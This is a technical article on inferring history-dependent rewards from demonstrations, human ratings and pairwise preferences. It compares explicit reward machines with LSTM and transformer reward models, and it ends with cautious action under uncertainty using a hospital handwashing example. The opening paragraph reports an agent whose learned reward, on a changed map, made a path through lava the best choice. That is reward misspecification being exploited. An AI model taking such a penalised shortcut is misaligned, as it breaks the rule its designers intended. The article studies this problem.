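Correct memory isn't always enough for a new environment. In 2017, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and drying tiles, which left the memoryless task of recharging and avoiding lava. A reward learned from demonstrations worked on the original map, but after they removed one charging tile, the path with the highest reward went through lava. As in the ward, the reward only penalized breaking the rule, and in the new layout accepting the penalty gave a higher total. An automaton that only accepts or rejects episodes doesn't allow this tradeoff, but it also gives no guidance when every available option breaks a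 rule.

### Reward models with a neural memory

In the ward example, the labels come from someone's actions. Another approach is to ask people to judge recorded behaviour and fit a neural network to their judgments. Early, Bewley and colleagues trained such models from a single score per episode in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022). They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a list of numbers from step to step. The network predicts a reward at each step, and training adjusts it until the predicted rewards add up to the episode's score.

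One of their five tasks resembles the ward rule, because a treasure is worth nothing unless the agent has first collected a key. On test episodes, the mean squared error in the predicted score was 7.76 for a memoryless network and 0.39 for the LSTM design that did best overall. The researchers also swapped some of the scores between episodes to imitate human error. On almost every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the scores before this LSTM became as inaccurate as the memoryless network with perfect scores. But a program generated all the scores from rules that depended on history, so the experiment shows that a network can recover this kind of rule but doesn't test whether people judge this way.

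Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used human judgments. The researchers themselves compared pairs of short clips and marked the better one, in sets of 100 to 1,000 pairs per task. Their model predicts the probability that clip 1 is better than clip 0 as

$$P(1\succ 0)=\frac{\exp\big(\sum_t w_t^1 r_t^1\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_t w_t^0 r_t^0\big)+\exp\big(\sum_t w_t^1 r_t^1\big)}.$$

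The reward $r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to time $t$, and the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole clip. The standard memoryless model is the special case in which $r_t$ depends only on the current state and action and every weight is 1. In four maze tasks, agents trained with the transformer's rewards scored 49 on average, compared with 24 for agents trained with an LSTM's rewards and 20 for those trained with a memoryless model's.

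Later results make this gap look less like an effect of human memory. In *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), researchers trained a memoryless model on the same human labels for eight other tasks, tuned it more carefully, and also trained it on shorter pieces of each clip. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), researchers collected new labels from about 100 crowdworkers and trained agents with three standard algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC). The average scores were:

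| Labels and tasks | Agent's algorithm | Memoryless reward | Transformer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, four mazes | IQL | 20 | 49 |
| Same source, eight movement and manipulation tasks | IQL | 68, or 84 after tuning | 79 |
| Crowdworkers, six mazes | IQL | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| Crowdworkers, six mazes | CQL | 37.1 | 50.1 |
| Crowdworkers, six mazes | TD3BC | 23.8 | 25.4 |

With the same crowdworker labels, the transformer's advantage depends heavily on how the agent learns. The scores also measure how well the agent does on the benchmark's own reward, not how well the model predicts people. The transformer did well even when a program labelled the clips using a memoryless reward. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer's rewards may simply be easier to learn from.

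Their better evidence for memory comes from a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. An agent trained with a memoryless reward failed, because judging whether the robot has done two rotations requires counting them.

### Recent studies with people

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) includes feedback that 50 evaluators gave while watching an agent. The researchers compared nearly identical moments that were at least 100 time steps apart in the same recording. These moments often received very different feedback, which the researchers took as strong evidence that people are inconsistent. But the feedback could also differ because of what happened earlier in the recording, since a mistake may bother someone more the second time. If several people rated the same recording and their ratings changed at the same points, random inconsistency would be an unlikely explanation.

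*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who could interrupt and redirect a robot. One hypothesis was that the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse to the person until they step in. Another was that it first improves and then gets worse. The moments before an interruption helped predict when people would step in, while the corrections were better for inferring the goal. Combining the two kinds of data worked well on both tasks, including for people whose data the model hadn't seen. The study shows that the timing of a correction is informative, but the learned value depends only on the current state and the goal, so a decline before the interruption may only mean that the robot was drifting off course.

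In other studies, researchers tell participants what to want. Participants in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) had to keep a mug upright and stay close to the table, among other objectives. Raters in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) were told that several hops in a row are better than one. Such studies test whether a method can recover a stated objective, but they provide little evidence of what people would want without instructions.

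In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), none of the tested methods predicted crowdsourced preferences well, possibly because the annotators wanted different things. If a model with memory is fitted to such labels, differences between annotators could look like an effect of history, as with pooled demonstrators.

### A wish or an error of judgment

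People's ratings can depend on history for two different reasons. A person may want something that depends on the order of events, as the ward rule does. Or they may judge each moment on its own but give some moments too much weight when they rate the whole episode. Psychologists call one version of this the peak-end rule, under which the most intense moment and the last one dominate the overall rating.

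Early and colleagues point out that both explanations can take the same mathematical form, a hidden state that changes over the episode and affects the reward. A better fit therefore can't show which one is right. The learner needs episodes for which the two make different predictions.

The four clips below allow a simple test of the ward rule. Each contains the same three events. One rater cares only about the rule. The other has no rule and scores each moment separately (−1 for waste, 0 for washing and 1 for the ward). It then multiplies the three scores by 1, 2 and 3 in order, so later moments count more.

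| Order of events | Rule kept? | Score from the rater who overweights the end |
|---|---|---|
| waste, wash, ward | Yes | 2 |
| ward, waste, wash | Yes | −1 |
| waste, ward, wash | No | 1 |
| wash, waste, ward | No | 1 |

The second and third clips are the most useful pair to compare, because a rater who cares about the rule prefers the second and a rater who overweights the end prefers the third. Comparing the first and last clips wouldn't help, because both raters prefer the first.

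Both clips in the useful pair also end in the same place, with clean hands. This matters because a rater may judge either the rewards in a clip or the quality of the decisions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a result that the usual models of human preference agree for full episodes that start and end in the same state, if moves are deterministic. If the clips also start in the same place, this difference between raters is less likely to confuse the result.

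Other kinds of data can help as well:

- **Ratings during the episode.** If entering the ward gets a worse rating after waste than after washing, the history affects the judgment of that moment. If only the final rating departs from the sum of the momentary ones, the error probably arises when the person combines them.
- **The person's own actions.** Someone who makes a detour to wash, at some cost to themselves, probably cares about more than how an episode ends.
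- **A second look.** The researcher can show people two of their own ratings that differ only because of the ending, and ask whether they stand by them.

None of these settles every case. A person's mood also depends on what has happened, and a change in mood can be a good reason to want something different. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should maximize a biased rating or the rating the person would give without the bias. They argue that the model should include the bias either way.

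The Preference Transformer uses the weights $w_t$ to predict people's choices but trains the agent only on the rewards $r_t$. This would remove the bias if the weights captured errors of judgment and the rewards captured what people wanted. But nothing in the training enforces that division, so part of what a person wanted could end up in the weights, which the agent isn't trained on.

### Explicit machines or neural memory

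The main argument for an explicit machine is that a person can read, correct and test it. In the ward example, a nurse could look at the two-state machine and add that hand gel also counts as washing. An engineer could check every route to the ward, or impose a known prohibition as Watanabe and colleagues do. Changing one transition leaves the rest of the rule intact.

*STL* (2023), however, concluded that formal rules about time and order are not inherently easy to understand. It tested how well people, including some without training in formal methods, could check a system against such rules, and the experts among them were overconfident about how readable the rules are. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) adds that software applies a rule even if the user who wrote it misunderstands it. Both works concern logical formulas, and a diagram with two states may be easier to follow. Still, a person's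 approval of a machine is weak evidence unless they can predict what it does on a few example episodes.

Neural models don't need an event list, so they suit goals that people can recognize but can't define, such as a well-performed gymnastics routine. They also handle gradual quantities more naturally than explicit machines do. In another task by Early and colleagues, the treasure's value rises in steps of 0.02, up to 1, while the agent stands in a charging zone. An explicit machine needs 51 states to store every level exactly, but the LSTM used two numbers.

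But neural memory can contain spurious distinctions too, and they are harder to find. In the key task, the LSTM's memory was limited to two numbers. These separated episodes with and without the key, but also reflected which of two starting areas the agent had come from. The researchers could see this because the memory was so small and they knew the true rule. They also tested the memory by running hand-written episodes through the networks. This method works for larger models as well, but only for errors that someone thinks to test.

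The agent also needs access to the memory. Kim and colleagues calculate each reward from a fixed number of past steps, so their model would not account for waste handled before those steps. The agents in their main experiments chose actions from the current state alone. Such an agent can't follow the ward rule at the junction, however accurate its reward model is. Early and colleagues avoid this by giving the agent the LSTM's memory as part of its observation.

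The two approaches can also work together. In *RLAF* (2025), an automaton ranks pieces of behaviour and a second model learns a reward from the rankings. This helps with training, but the preferences come from the automaton, so they provide no new evidence about what a person wants. When the rule matters for safety, it is sensible to let a network recognize events such as washing and keep the rule in an explicit machine. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) offers a way to learn that machine from comparisons, again by merging the states of a prefix tree.

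### What each kind of evidence can support

Demonstrations alone can support the claim that the expert's behaviour requires certain distinctions, given the labels and an expert who behaves consistently. Adding a model of how the expert chooses can also support the claim that a machine explains the behaviour in that environment. Neither claim establishes what the expert would do in situations the record doesn't cover or, as shaping shows, what the expert values. For example, the two-state machine for the mice describes a change in behaviour, but calling the states "thirsty" and "exploring" is an interpretation.

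Recorded rewards support a stronger claim, because if they are correct and have full coverage, they determine the reward for that environment. But they show what a person wanted only if their source reflected it correctly. A designer's reward function may leave out the washing rule, and human ratings may include the errors of judgment described above.

Queries can cover situations the environment never produced. The hospital could ask the porter what to do when the basin is broken, or whether washing matters on the way to the loading bay. People who can't give numbers can compare episodes instead, as REMAP allows. If the answers agree with the demonstrations and the rewards, one can reasonably claim to know the person's rule for the listed events and the kinds of situation the questions covered.

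### Acting when several machines remain

The agent can safely keep a single machine if the differences between the candidates can't matter in the new environment. But if the candidates lead to different actions and a mistake would be serious, the agent should keep them all.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia choose the single most probable machine, partly because it is unclear what averaging machines would mean. Averaging transition tables makes no sense, but an agent can run all the machines side by side on the same labels and average their rewards at each step, weighted by the machines' probabilities. Together they form a larger reward machine whose states are combinations of the original ones. Maximizing its reward gives the best expected return over the candidates.

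The average can still be risky. Take the building with the distant basin and two of the earlier machines, one that gives 0.5 for entering soiled and one that gives −10. If the strict machine has probability $p$, entering soiled is worth

$$0.5(1-p)-10p=0.5-10.5p$$

on average, compared with 0.36 for washing first. The agent therefore enters soiled if $p$ is below about 1.3%. With so few demonstrations of what happens when washing is inconvenient, a probability that small could easily come from the prior.

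A more cautious agent compares how much it could lose by being wrong. It loses about 0.14 if it washes and the lenient machine is correct, whereas it loses more than 10 if it enters soiled and the strict machine is correct. It should therefore wash, even if the strict machine is unlikely.

This comparison needs a common scale, which demonstrations often don't provide. Here the scale comes from both machines giving a reward of 1 for entering clean. Without such a reference point, multiplying either machine's rewards could make it dominate.

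Caution also becomes impractical if the agent keeps every machine that fits, because some of them will forbid harmless actions for arbitrary reasons. It helps to have someone who knows the task rule out some machines, and to ask about the points on which the rest differ. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the learner updates its beliefs after each answer, so its later questions depend on earlier answers. The robot porter should first ask whether it may ever enter the ward soiled. Until someone answers, it should wash before entering, or wait outside if there is no basin.
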